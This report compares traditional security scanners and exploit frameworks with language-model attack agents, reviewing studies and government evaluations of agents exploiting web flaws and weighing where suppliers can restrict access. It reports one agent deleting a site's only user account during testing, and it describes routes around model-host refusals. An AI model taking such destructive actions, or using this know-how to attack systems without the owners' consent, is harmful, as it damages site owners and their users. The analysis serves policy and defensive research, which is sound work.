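# What the history of Nessus, Metasploit and similar tools predicts about access controls for plain-English attack agents

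## What vulnerability scanners, exploit frameworks and attack agents do

Security testers look for weaknesses in computer systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Most of their software works equally well for unauthorised attacks, which makes it dual-use. Well-known dual-use tools include Nessus, Metasploit, Burp Suite and Cobalt Strike. Some suppliers give such tools away, some sell them to anyone, and some sell only to buyers they have checked.

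Plain-English attack agents, a newer kind of dual-use tool, are language-model systems that turn a written description of an attack (say, "try accessing another user's invoice") into actions against a target. AI companies and governments now have to decide who may use them and on what terms, and the older tools are the obvious precedent. The restrictions that suppliers placed on scanners may show which restrictions suit these agents, but that depends a good deal on how the tools work, because a supplier can only restrict the parts of a tool that it controls.

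### Authorised and unauthorised testing

A penetration test is an attack that the system's owner has agreed to. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) divides a full test into reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning, exploitation (using a weakness to get in), privilege escalation (gaining more rights on the machine), lateral movement (reaching other machines) and reporting. A criminal attack goes through the same phases except reporting. It lacks the owner's permission, but that difference can't be seen in the traffic that reaches the target.

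Suppliers mostly deal with this by telling users to get permission. *Getting Started*, the guide to ZAP, a free program for testing websites, tells readers to attack only applications they have permission to test and warns that an attack can damage a site's functions and data. Metasploit's developers welcome anyone who wants to get better at hacking things "(that you have permission to hack)". Neither program requires proof of permission. The ambiguity also appears in official catalogues. *Cobalt Strike* (2017), an entry in a public reference on attackers' methods from the non-profit MITRE, describes a commercial product and gives its type as malware.

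### How a web scanner works

A vulnerability scanner sends prepared checks to a system and reports known or typical weaknesses. *YURASCANNER* (Stafeev, Recktenwald and colleagues) divides a website scanner into a crawler, which finds the pages and the places where the site accepts input, and an attack module, which tests those places.

The user enters a web address, and the crawler follows links and submits forms from there to map the site. ZAP's traditional crawler reads links from each page's code. ZAP also has a slower crawler that drives a real browser, for sites that build their pages with JavaScript.

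The scanner then tests "insertion points" one at a time by sending prepared inputs to each. PortSwigger, the company that makes Burp Suite, uses this term for any piece of data in a request that the server might process, such as a search term or a cookie. PortSwigger's *Auditing* grades the checks by their possible side effects. Light checks make small changes that are unlikely to look malicious. Medium checks may set off alarms or log users out, and intrusive checks can permanently destroy data. Passive checks only read the ordinary traffic and send nothing extra.

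After each input, the scanner checks the response for typical signs of a weakness, such as a database error after a malformed entry. It lists matches in a report as alerts sorted by risk, each with the page address and the response as evidence.

All of this runs on fixed rules. Even the order of testing in Burp Suite comes from a formula, which gives 80% of the weight to how much new input surface an item exposes and 20% to how likely it is to touch sensitive data or change something. The scanner needs no account of what the website is for. That makes it fast and repeatable, and it also explains most of what it misses:

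- Crawlers typically pick the next link from a queue or at random, as Stafeev and colleagues point out, and so they seldom hit on a sequence such as filling a shopping cart before paying. One vulnerable form in their paper sits behind six steps that have to come in the right order.
- ZAP's crawlers fill in forms with default data. If a registration form wants a valid email address, the random string fails, and whatever lies behind the form may go untested.
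- Pages behind a login stay out of ZAP's reach unless the user has configured the login first.

Broken access control, a flaw that lets a user see or do what only another user or role should, is harder for scanners to find. ZAP's developers say that automated vulnerability scanning will not find such flaws and that people have to test for them by hand. When a site shows one customer's records to another, the response is a normal, well-formed page with no error for a scanner to match, and whether it is a leak depends on who was supposed to see it.

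### Five tools that are easy to confuse

Of the famous names, only ZAP and Burp Suite are web scanners proper (and both include tools for testing by hand as well).

Nessus, made by Tenable, is mainly a network scanner with some web checks. Most of the ready-made scans in Tenable's *Scan Templates* look for live machines, missing patches, malware and bad configuration, or compare a system's settings with an industry standard. The web application templates come only with the Expert edition and require an extra component, which the user has to download. Each Nessus check is a plugin, and the feed that delivers new plugins is a large part of what customers pay for. A copy that stops receiving the feed becomes outdated as people discover new weaknesses.

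Metasploit is an exploit framework, a program that supplies and runs code for gaining access through a weakness. Nessus reports that a server lacks a patch, whereas Metasploit can use the unpatched weakness to get into the server. *Metasploit Framework*, by Rapid7, which maintains the tool, describes it as a collection of modules. An exploit module targets one specific vulnerability, and a payload is the code that runs once the exploit succeeds. Post-exploitation modules collect information from the compromised machine or extend the attacker's access. Some auxiliary modules are themselves scanners, which probably adds to the confusion between scanners and exploit frameworks.

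Cobalt Strike is used even later in an attack. Its owner, Fortra, sells it for imitating an intruder who is already inside a network, and in *Cobalt Strike* contrasts it with penetration tests, which "focus on access". Its main component sits on a compromised machine and communicates slowly, in traffic that the operator can shape to look normal. Technically it has little in common with a tool that tests websites, but it matters for the comparison because its makers vetted the buyers they sold it to.

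### How a browser agent works

*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines a web agent as a system that combines a language model with browser automation. A web agent takes an instruction in ordinary language and adapts its steps to what the page returns, whereas older automation tools such as Selenium follow a script a programmer wrote in advance.

Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the company's guide for developers who want its Claude models to operate a browser, lays out the loop in detail:

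1. The developer's application sends the model the user's instruction, along with a list of browser actions the model may request.
2. The model returns one or more requests, for example to open an address and read the page.
3. The application carries them out in a real browser and sends back the result. For a page, this can be a text list of its links, buttons and fields, each with a reference tag.
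4. The model requests the next action, such as a click on the second link, and the application returns the outcome. This repeats until the model answers in text.

Google's version, described in *Computer Use*, relies on screenshots and screen coordinates but follows the same cycle. *WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) compared six language-model systems for scanning and penetration testing and found that all of them follow a pattern of perception, decision and feedback. Some drive a browser, and others send web requests directly or type commands. Each system records its actions and their results, and uses that record to choose the next action.

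This is why an agent can complete a workflow that a crawler can't. Stafeev and colleagues built their scanner on the idea that language models have probably learned from the public manuals of many web applications. A model trained on such text can predict that payment comes after the shopping cart without a hand-written rule.

Nothing in the loop is specific to security, so an agent that can fill in a travel booking can also carry out a browser probe, a sequence of browser actions that tests whether a website permits something it should forbid. Withholding browser control from language models would affect everyone who wants them to fill in forms, whereas withholding Metasploit would inconvenience a fairly small profession, because it has hardly any use outside security work.

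Scanners and agents are also becoming harder to tell apart. Hutchings (2026), in *Introducing Burp AT*, announced a public beta that puts agents inside Burp Suite, where they use its existing tools. PortSwigger's *Burp AT* suggests tasks that users can request by typing, such as testing whether a changed parameter exposes another user's data, which is a check for broken access control.

### What the user must know

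A basic scan takes almost no skill. A ZAP user pastes in an address and presses a button, and a Nessus user picks a template and lists the machines to scan. Users need more skill to set up logins, explore what the crawler missed and work out which alerts are real.

Metasploit demands more of its users. They do not have to know how to write an exploit, but the documentation says they should do "homework" to find out which versions of a product are vulnerable, what conditions the server has to meet, which setups the developers tested, and whether a failed attempt could crash the service. The same guide says the safest course is to recreate the target's environment and try the exploit there first. Cobalt Strike is meant for professionals who can plan and run an intrusion over time, and who may want to write scripts.

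To use an attack agent, a person mainly needs to be able to say what they want. PortSwigger tells its customers that any testing task they can describe is worth trying, but that the target should be well defined and they should be able to verify the result themselves. Zeng and colleagues argue that such systems substantially reduce the expertise needed to find and exploit weaknesses. Some knowledge still helps, since a person who has never heard of broken access control is less likely to ask for a test of it, but the request is short and anyone can copy it.

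### Five places where a supplier can apply a restriction

A supplier can restrict the code, the supply of new checks, who can buy the tool, which targets it can be used against, or the model. The first four restrictions apply to both scanners and agents, at least in principle, but restrictions on the model are new.

The supplier can keep the code to itself, or release it under a licence that forbids certain uses. Metasploit's framework, which has a permissive licence, and ZAP are both open source, so anyone can download, study and change them. Several frameworks for building browser agents are also open source. Once a working copy runs on somebody else's machine, the supplier has no practical way to take it back.

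A supplier can give a vulnerability scanner away and still control the feed of plugins that add new checks, by charging for it or delaying it for some users. That control lasts as long as people want current checks. The equivalent for an agent is less clear because an agent composes its tests as it goes, but access to newer models is perhaps the closest.

Buyer screening means checking a customer's identity and stated purpose before supplying a tool. Fortra asks would-be customers of Cobalt Strike to request a quote, which at least gives it a chance to ask questions. But screening happens before delivery, and the buyer or someone else may misuse the tool afterward.

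A tool can refuse to act against any target outside an approved list, but how much this prevents misuse depends on who writes the list. ZAP's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a "protected" mode that attacks only sites the user has marked as in scope. Burp AT blocks any action that the user's settings do not allow, and PortSwigger enforces this in its own software because a model could fail to follow a written instruction. Both features protect a careful tester from accidents, but they do not stop a user from putting a stranger's website on the list. A company that runs the scanner on its own servers can also require proof of control, a technical check that the user controls the website. For example, the user may have to add a record to the site's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory.

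When an AI company hosts the model, every turn of the agent's loop passes through the company's servers, and the company can refuse at any turn. No supplier of a downloadable scanner has been able to see its customers' work in this way. Google runs a safety check on the actions its model proposes and can require the user to confirm risky ones, though an attacker would presumably confirm them. With Anthropic's tool, the browser runs on the customer's side, so websites receive requests from the customer's network address, and Anthropic receives only the page content that the customer's application sends back. That content may reveal a lot about what the agent is doing, but it reveals much less about whether the website's owner agreed to it. If the model is open-weight, people can download its parameters and run it without the developer's involvement, so the loop doesn't pass through the developer's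 servers.

### Four questions for every case

The cases differ in age, product and business model, so comparing them takes a fixed set of questions:

1. What did the supplier, or a government, restrict?
2. For what reason?
3. Could the supplier enforce it?
4. What could attackers get freely instead?

The reason for a restriction matters because one designed to protect revenue can look just like one designed to prevent misuse. A company that charges for its plugin feed may sell it to anyone who pays, so its revenue is not evidence that it kept attackers out.

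The fourth question, and the easiest to forget, is what else an attacker could have used. Even if a supplier screens its buyers perfectly, the screening may make little difference when a free program does the same job. The comparison should be with tools that were available at the time and that an attacker of ordinary skill could have used. If the free alternative is source code that only an expert can get running, restricting the finished product may still be useful.

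## A browser agent that tests websites from plain-English attack descriptions

Pasupuleti, Bayyavarapu and Tyagi (2026), in *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance*, describe a framework that tests websites from written instructions, such as "try accessing another user's invoice". Most of the paper, which came out in May 2026, is about generating test scripts rather than security. Changes to a site's pages had broken the scripts in a suite of 200 automated tests so often that the suite became useless, and the team wanted a language model to write the scripts instead. At first about 55% of the generated scripts worked. After several fixes the figure was 93%, if a script counts as working when at least 80% of its steps complete. Only 71% completed every step.

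Security testing was an unplanned benefit of the framework, which can follow instructions such as "log in as User A, then try viewing User B's invoice". The paper outlines some attack patterns but supplies no exploit code or library of prepared checks, so there is no plugin feed to charge for or withhold.

### From the sentence to the verdict

The paper contains no full trace of the invoice test, but its description of the parts implies roughly this sequence:

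1. The tester enters the site's address and types the instruction. The framework puts both in a job queue with a session identifier.
2. The framework reads the page at that address, and a language model drafts a script. For the invoice, the script has to log in as User A, get the identifier of an invoice that belongs to User B, and request that invoice directly.
3. Before anything runs, the framework repairs the script. It replaces clicks on ambiguous links with direct visits to the address, uses nearby headings and labels to tell similar buttons apart, and adds pauses where the site may be slow. It also scores the script from 0 to 100, and the model has to rewrite anything below 60.
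4. A worker program starts a browser inside an isolated container and carries out the steps. The agent works from the page's code and from screenshots. If a button is missing, it waits and tries again, or looks for the button another way.
5. The agent reports whether the attack succeeded, going by what a browser can observe: the server's response code, a redirect, an error message or a change in the page. If User B's invoice appears, the site has a flaw. If the site refuses or sends User A back to the login page, it has passed.

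The tester's sentence names two users and implies that the invoice belongs to only one of them. A scanner usually cannot get that information.

### Why scanners tend to miss the flaw

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) also uses an invoice to explain the problem. In its example, the website checks that a visitor has logged in, then returns any invoice the visitor requests without checking whose it is. The same code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents, so nobody can write a general rule for who may read an invoice, whereas a rule against SQL injection (input that alters a database query) holds for every site.

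Barach (2026) points out in *AuthProbe* that the malicious request and the site's reply both look ordinary, so a scanner that tests from outside with a single login has little to distinguish the attack from normal use. Barach's main example is McHire, a recruitment chatbot platform. In 2025 two researchers found that it returned applicants' details to a logged-in user who counted down through the applicant numbers. The flaw potentially exposed around 64 million records, though the vendor disputes the scale.

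The server's reply may not show whether an attack worked either. *BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 published access-control flaws. One site reported success when it had changed nothing, while another answered an unauthorised request to delete a user with a redirect and no clear message. The browser agent faces the same problem because it bases its verdict on much the same signals.

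Scanners can find these flaws if somebody tells them who owns what. ZAP's *Access Control Testing* describes an add-on in which the tester sets up several users and marks pages as allowed or denied for each one. ZAP then tries every address as every user and reports where the site broke the rules. AuthProbe, Barach's own scanner, needs less help. It takes two or more accounts and requests a list of each account's records. Then it requests one account's records while logged in as another, and reports a leak if the site returns them. It found every leak planted in a practice site that Barach built, and reported none in a corrected version. It uses no language model, but it needs a machine-readable description of the site's interface, and it tests only whether one account can read another's records, not whether it can change or delete them.

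The agent's advantage over a scanner is mostly that it is easier to set up. Its user types a sentence instead of configuring two logins and a set of rules, as a ZAP user has to.

That sentence may also matter more than the model. Duarte and colleagues tested several tools on 30 known access-control flaws in real applications. Two conventional code analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none. A language-model agent given no particular direction found 3. The same model found 19 when the researchers' software made it go through the application route by route and work out what each route should guarantee. These tools all read source code, so the numbers don't carry over to a browser. But they suggest that a capable model finds few such flaws until it is told where to look and what should hold. A request about User B's invoice tells it both.

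### Results on four applications

Pasupuleti and colleagues tested the security features on an online shop, a business dashboard, a content-management system and a banking portal. They had already audited all four by hand and knew of 47 vulnerabilities. An issue the agent flagged counted as a true finding only if a second author could reproduce the attack, and as a false positive if human review found the behaviour harmless.

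| Type of flaw | Detected | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication bypass (reaching a protected page without logging in) | 85% | 8% |
| Session (for example, a login that still works after logout) | 90% | 5% |
| Access control (User B's invoice) | 78% | 12% |
| Input validation (a form that accepts malicious input) | 95% | 3% |

The agent's findings included missing login checks on 3 of 15 endpoints, and a user-profile page with the same fault as the invoice example.

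Each test costs between $0.03 and $0.15 in model fees, and ten workers could run 450 tests an hour. Running at full speed would therefore cost at most about $70 an hour, plus a little for the machines, which is too little to deter many attackers.

The agent can find only flaws that show up in the browser, so the paper excludes weak cryptography, for example, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets the server itself to send requests. The paper follows the 2021 edition of a ranking of security risks by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security. Broken access control is still first in the newer edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), but the category now includes server-side request forgery, so leaving that flaw out creates a bigger gap than it used to.

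### How much 47 vulnerabilities can show

The paper does not report how many of the 47 flaws belonged to each type. If they were split evenly, each type would have about 12, and one missed flaw would change a detection rate by about 8.5 percentage points. The gap between access control (78%) and authentication bypass (85%) is only 7 points. The ambiguous replies that Dharmaadi and colleagues describe may well explain the low access-control figure, but one flaw more or less would be enough to reverse the order of the two types.

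Each rate is also very uncertain. If the agent found 9 of 12 access-control flaws, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 47% to 91%. Pasupuleti and colleagues give such intervals for their ordinary website tests but not for the security results.

The four published rates can't all come from a single run on 47 flaws divided among the four types. The smallest whole-number counts that round to those rates are 11 out of 13, 9 out of 10, 7 out of 9 and 18 out of 19, which would require at least 51 flaws. The rates are probably averages, since the authors mention averaging over five runs, but they don't explain how they combined the runs for the security tests. They report that the same test suite varied by 15% between runs on identical code, mostly because of network delays.

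Two features of the study's design probably make the agent look better than it is. The 47 flaws are the ones the authors had found, so any flaw that both their audit and the agent missed doesn't count against it. The paper also doesn't report who wrote the attack descriptions, which matters because someone who already knows that the profile page leaks will write a better instruction than someone who doesn't.

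The paper's biggest omission is a comparison with ZAP or any other scanner on the same four applications. It times the framework only against hand-written test scripts. A conventional scanner might match the agent's 95% rate on input-validation flaws, which are the kind it was designed to find. On access control, the agent should do better than a scanner in its default settings, but it's much less clear that it would beat ZAP with access rules or AuthProbe with two accounts. Other researchers have compared language-model tools directly with scanners (including YuraScanner, the crawler by Stafeev and colleagues), but their results don't show how a scanner would do on these 47 flaws.

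The experiment is decent evidence that an agent can find real flaws of the invoice type from a plain-English description. It doesn't show how often the agent finds them, or whether it does better than earlier tools.

### Earlier tools that turned English into attacks

Pasupuleti and colleagues believe that security testing driven by natural language is new. The idea is at least eight years old.

*A Natural Language Programming Approach for Requirements-based Security Testing* (Mai, Pastore and colleagues, 2018) describes software that turns written attack scenarios into runnable tests by matching the phrases of each step to functions in a web-testing library. In one scenario, which is close to the invoice test, a malicious user logs in under each role and requests pages that belong to other roles. On a healthcare system, 12 generated tests found all nine vulnerabilities that engineers had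 found by hand, with no false alarms. But the English had to follow a strict template, with keywords such as IF and FOREACH, and engineers still had to supply about 15 input values and 11 settings per test.

In *HIJaX* (2021), Frempong, Snyder and colleagues trained a translation model to turn English sentences into code for cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a website run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. They then used an automated browser to enter the code into three websites made for practising attacks. HIJaX could produce only the kinds of attack it had seen in training, and it did not explore a site or adjust to what it found. The team thought they were the first to go directly from a description of an attack to the code for it.

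The May 2026 paper cites neither. The documentation page *multi user access control*, for Escape's commercial scanner, also describes a setting where the customer writes in ordinary language what the scanner should check between users. It is unclear whether that setting came before or after May 2026.

The combination does look new. The tester can word the request freely, and an agent works out the steps on a live site and changes them when a page isn't as expected. This combination matters more for access controls than who was first. Mai and colleagues' software was of little use to anyone who wouldn't learn the template, and HIJaX needed a specially built collection of attack code, but a general-purpose model removes both obstacles.

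### "No security expertise required"

Pasupuleti and colleagues want people without security training to be able to run these tests. They argue that most teams have no security engineer, so nobody can configure tools like ZAP or interpret their output, and the tools sit unused. The goal is sensible, and a plain-English interface helps with configuration.

It helps less with the rest. Another sample instruction, "submit the form without the CSRF token", is plain English only to somebody who knows that a CSRF token is a hidden value that lets a site check where a form came from. The paper also acknowledges that people must review the findings before acting on them, given false-positive rates of 3% to 12%. In the paper's own evaluation, one of the authors did this review. A tester with no security background would have to trust the report or find a colleague who can check it.

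There is little direct evidence on beginners, but HIJaX provides some. In *HIJAX*, a master's thesis on a later version of the tool, Frempong (2022) gave 36 students a set of attack-related tasks. All but four were from outside the cybersecurity programme. Twenty-one could use HIJaX and 15 could search the web. When asked to identify what a piece of attack code did, the HIJaX group was right 68% of the time and the search group 58%. The gap was wider on the two tasks that required them to produce attack code, where the HIJaX group scored 58% and 33% and the search group 33% and 0%. The samples were very small (judging by the percentages, only about a dozen of the 21 HIJaX users answered the first code-writing task), and the tool was primitive by current standards. Still, the results suggest that describing an attack in English helps beginners most with work they could not otherwise do at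 all.

The agent's errors make it a poor substitute for a security engineer, but they matter much less to an attacker who only wants to get at other people's invoices. A defender who relies on the agent misses roughly a fifth of the known access-control flaws and has to sort out the false alarms. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, and can usually spot a false alarm by trying to exploit it.

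### Guardrails, and whom they protect

The framework has several built-in safeguards, and the paper reports how often some of them blocked something. It describes the safeguards only briefly, so the right-hand column is partly a judgement.

| Safeguard | Reported blocks | Mainly protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input validation, which stops dangerous patterns before they reach the browser | 847 | The testing service |
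| HTML sanitisation, which removes unsafe code | 234 | The testing service and its users |
| Isolated containers | Not given | The service's machines, against hostile web pages |
| Database rules that limit which records each user can reach | 156 | The service's customers, from one another |
| Rate limit | 89 | The service's capacity, and perhaps the target |
| Audit trail | Not given | The operator, after something has gone wrong |

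Pasupuleti and colleagues report a success rate of 100% for three of these and 97.8% for the rate limit, but they don't explain how they counted attempts that should have failed. They also don't explain how the agent detected 95% of input-validation flaws when its own input validation blocks script tags and similar patterns, which a test for such flaws normally has to send.

Hardly any of this protects the owner of the website under test. The rate limit might slow an attack down, and the audit trail might help to identify the attacker if accounts are tied to real people. But the paper describes no check that the user is authorized to attack the address they enter. A new job consists of a session identifier, a target address and the instructions, with no approved list of targets and no proof that the user controls the site. The paper's discussion of misuse covers malicious web pages that might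 hijack the agent, but not malicious users. The need for two logins does not establish authorization either, since many websites let anyone open an account.

The agent is meant for companies that test their own software, where testers already have permission. AuthProbe is for similar users, but it still refuses to scan anything beyond the local machine until the operator confirms that they have authorisation. Barach concedes that this won't stop a determined person. It does prevent accidents, and it makes the user state that they have permission.

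The framework's developers could probably enforce a stricter rule if they ran it as a hosted service. But the paper's supplementary materials include configurations and evaluation scripts, and the framework runs in ordinary containers, so anyone running their own copy would also control any check in it. The company that hosts the language model could refuse the instruction, but according to the paper, the framework works with models from several providers. A user refused by one might just switch to another, or to a freely downloadable attack agent such as Villager.

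An attacker who wanted only the invoice test could run it without a language model, since ZAP and AuthProbe are both free. They need some setup, but a competent attacker could manage that without much trouble. Restricting the agent would therefore mostly affect people who can describe the attack but couldn't configure these tools.

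## Tests of language-model agents against conventional scanners

Restricting attack agents makes most sense if they can do things that ZAP, Metasploit and other free tools can't. Researchers have run agents and scanners against the same flaws several times since 2024. In the two best-known experiments the scanners found nothing, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because of how the researchers set up the comparisons.

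### GPT-4 against published flaws

One-day vulnerabilities are publicly disclosed flaws that remain unpatched on some systems. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 of them in open-source web applications, container software and Python packages. They wrote a 91-line program that connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to a browser, a terminal, web search and a code interpreter, and let this agent attack copies of the vulnerable software.

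When given the published descriptions, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) within five attempts each. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time, so each successful exploit cost $8.80 in model fees on average. Nine other models, eight of them open, exploited none of the flaws. ZAP and Metasploit neither found nor exploited any.

Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of 15 flaws (7%). It identified the right flaw in a third of cases but usually couldn't exploit it. It also tended to keep trying variations of one kind of attack, such as SQL injection, instead of moving on to another.

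Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) tackled this problem in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* by dividing the work among agents. Several of them had also worked on the 2024 experiment. In their system, a planning agent explores the site, and a manager sends in specialists, each with tools and reading material for one kind of attack. The targets were 14 web flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended. The researchers treated them as zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning flaws not yet known to the software's maker, so the agents got no description of them and could not look them up online.

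The team of agents exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, about twice the rate of a lone GPT-4 agent, and 18% on single attempts, about four times the lone agent's rate. ZAP and Metasploit again exploited none. A preprint of the study gave 53% instead of 42%, but with so few targets that is a difference of one or two flaws. A standard 95% confidence interval for the published figure is about 21% to 67%.

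An attack on flusity-CMS, a content-management system, shows why the number of attempts matters. On its first run, the agent specialising in cross-site scripting logged in, listed some ideas and stopped. On the second, it planted a script in a post, which worked but exploited a different flaw from the one in the public catalogue. On the third, it found the catalogued flaw in a picture-gallery add-on.

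### Why the scanners scored zero

Metasploit is an odd choice of baseline because it can exploit a flaw only if somebody has already written a module for it. Eleven of the 15 flaws in the 2024 experiment became public in the last ten weeks or so before the paper came out, which left little time to write modules. Fang and colleagues describe Metasploit as a scanner that cannot exploit anything autonomously, and they don't mention modules when describing their set-up. If no modules existed for these flaws, Metasploit was certain to score zero.

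ZAP looks for general patterns and is a better comparison, at least for websites. But the researchers could not run either scanner on several of the 15 flaws, such as those in Python packages, and the scanners' 0% success rate still includes these. The headline figure also compares an agent that had read a description of each flaw with scanners that cannot use one. Without the descriptions, the agent in the 2024 test exploited one flaw and the scanners exploited none.

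The later experiment is fairer, since neither the agents nor the scanners got a description of the flaws and all 14 targets were web applications. Half of the flaws were cross-site scripting or SQL injection, which ZAP checks for. But Zhu and colleagues gave their agents user accounts where an attack needed one, and they don't mention doing the same for ZAP. Without an account, ZAP could not have reached the flusity-CMS gallery.

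The agents also used scanners themselves. One specialist operated ZAP, and the SQL injection specialist had sqlmap, a free program that automatically finds and exploits that type of flaw. So the experiment partly compares ZAP on its own with ZAP operated by a language model.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a test on 40 critical web flaws, shows more clearly how much such tools contribute. With GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the best agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without a description of the flaw and 25% with one, though the paper's introduction gives 13% for the runs with a description. When the team of agents had no description, 68% of its successes were thefts of data from a database, which the researchers credit to sqlmap. In one run, sqlmap had already found the weak point when the supervising agent told its specialist to write attack inputs by hand. All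 12 inputs failed, and the specialist got the data only after going back to sqlmap.

The score of zero indicates that an attacker who simply downloads ZAP and enters an address would probably have failed to exploit these flaws. It is much weaker evidence about what an experienced tester could do with the same free tools. Zhu and colleagues included only flaws they had exploited by hand, so skilled people could already exploit all 14.

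### YuraScanner and Black Widow

Stafeev and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison between their tool, YuraScanner, and Black Widow, an older academic scanner that explores sites by choosing its next action at random. YuraScanner uses GPT-4 to list the tasks a website offers, such as creating a coupon, and to carry them out. It then passes the forms it finds to Black Widow's attack engine. Both tools look for cross-site scripting in the same way, so any difference in results should come from how they explore the site. Black Widow is also a stronger baseline than ZAP, which it had beaten in earlier tests.

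Each tool ran for four hours, with a login, on each of 20 real applications. YuraScanner found 12 previously unknown flaws and Black Widow found 3, two of which YuraScanner also found. But 11 of YuraScanner's 12 were in a single application, which the paper does not name because the developers gave no date for a fix. On the other 19 applications, Black Widow found two flaws and YuraScanner found one.

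The flaw that YuraScanner missed was in Leantime, a project-management tool. It may have missed the flaw because it locked itself out. One of the tasks it had generated was to delete a user, and it deleted the only account on the system.

The researchers also measured how much of each site the tools reached on ten of the applications. Black Widow found 1,130 forms and 9,725 web addresses, while YuraScanner found 971 forms and 7,175 addresses. However, Black Widow missed 632 of the forms that YuraScanner found. About 14% of YuraScanner's forms lay more than three steps into a task, and none of the conventional crawlers in the study reached those.

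I put much more weight on the coverage figures than on the 12-to-3 result, which depends on one badly flawed application.

 They suggest that the two methods work best together.

### Agents with more and less freedom

An agent can also work more like a scanner. *AWE* (Jaswal and Baghel, 2026) describes one that follows a fixed procedure for each type of flaw. The language model only chooses which procedures to run and writes inputs to get past a site's filters. The paper compares this agent's results with those published for MAPTA, a general agent that can run any code. The targets were 104 practice applications, each with a hidden string that only a successful attack reveals.

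| | AWE | MAPTA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All applications | 54 of 104 | 80 of 104 |
| Cross-site scripting | 20 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| SQL injection (ordinary form) | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Command injection (input that runs as a command on the server) | 5 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Average time | 53 seconds | 191 seconds |
| Total model fees | $7.73 | $21.38 |

AWE did this with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than MAPTA's GPT-5. AWE's fixed procedures made it cheap to run and good at finding cross-site scripting, but it did worse on flaws that take several dependent steps to exploit. Between them, the two agents solved 89 of the 104 challenges. The study didn't test a conventional scanner, so it shows only that some scanner-like structure helps an agent with the flaws that scanners already look for.

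Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave agents a harder task in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, and the agents did much worse. The agents received source code and a description for each of 80 published web flaws. They had to get the application running, find the flaw, write an exploit and prove that it worked. The best of nine combinations of agent and model succeeded on 22.5% of the flaws within three attempts.

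Many runs failed before any attack began, because no combination could set up more than 39% of the applications. A real attacker can skip that step because the victim's site is already running. But the agents struggled even when the researchers gave them a working application and the exact line of code at fault. The best combination's exploit code ran without errors in 70% of cases but triggered the flaw in only 21%. Logins were a common obstacle, partly because the researchers had barred the agents from using a browser. An agent with a browser might have done better.

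### What the researchers kept back

These teams chose different access controls for their own tools. Fang and colleagues left their prompt out of the public paper and offered it on request. Zhu and colleagues released neither code nor prompts, because OpenAI had asked them to keep their agents confidential. Stafeev and colleagues were concerned that people could use YuraScanner to create fake accounts or scrape websites, so they screen applicants for its code and require them to state their objectives. Jaswal and Baghel made AWE's source code public.

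Withholding the code probably achieved little. A competent programmer could write something like the 91-line agent fairly quickly, and AWE is now free. Access to GPT-4 was a far better point of control at the time, because every open model in the first two experiments scored zero. Those open models date from 2024 or earlier, though, so the result doesn't apply to current ones.

### The level in December 2026

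The best current models are far more capable than the ones in these experiments. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI research body, the AI Security Institute, describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In April 2026 a model had, for the first time, completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in.

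*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and $429. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. It considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models.

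The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what those safeguards have to prevent, not what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model extra access.

The lack of defenders may matter a lot. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. This finding is hard to reconcile with Zero Energy, unless the head start made a large difference or the two evaluators define "hardened" differently.

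The institute tested only language models on this network. A vulnerability scanner could at most have listed individual weaknesses, leaving a person to work out how to combine them into a break-in.

### Where agents do better

Flaws in business rules are, in principle, the clearest example of what scanners miss. The ACIDRain attack exploits one such flaw by sending simultaneous requests to an online shop so that a customer can spend the same money twice. Attackers used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. Like a leaked invoice, a double purchase gives a scanner no error to match, and whether the flaw exists depends on how the shop's database handles simultaneous requests. GPT-4 carried out the attack on a test shop in Fang and colleagues' experiment, but it had been told which attack to use.

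Few tests directly compare agents with scanners on business-rule flaws. Zhu and colleagues included among their targets a flaw in the shop software PrestaShop that let anyone download any invoice, but they don't discuss it in their case studies. The test of the May 2026 browser agent did not include a scanner.

Agents also adapt better to unfamiliar sites. Stafeev and colleagues checked YuraScanner's work by hand on ten applications, and it had no site-specific configuration except for the login. It completed 61% of the valid tasks, counting those in which it reached only the second-to-last step. It was worse at guessing what a site could do, and 23% of the tasks it proposed did not exist there.

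The evidence is strongest for chaining steps. A Metasploit user has to decide which modules to run and in what order. The Astra models made those decisions themselves for hours at a time, on a network they had not seen before.

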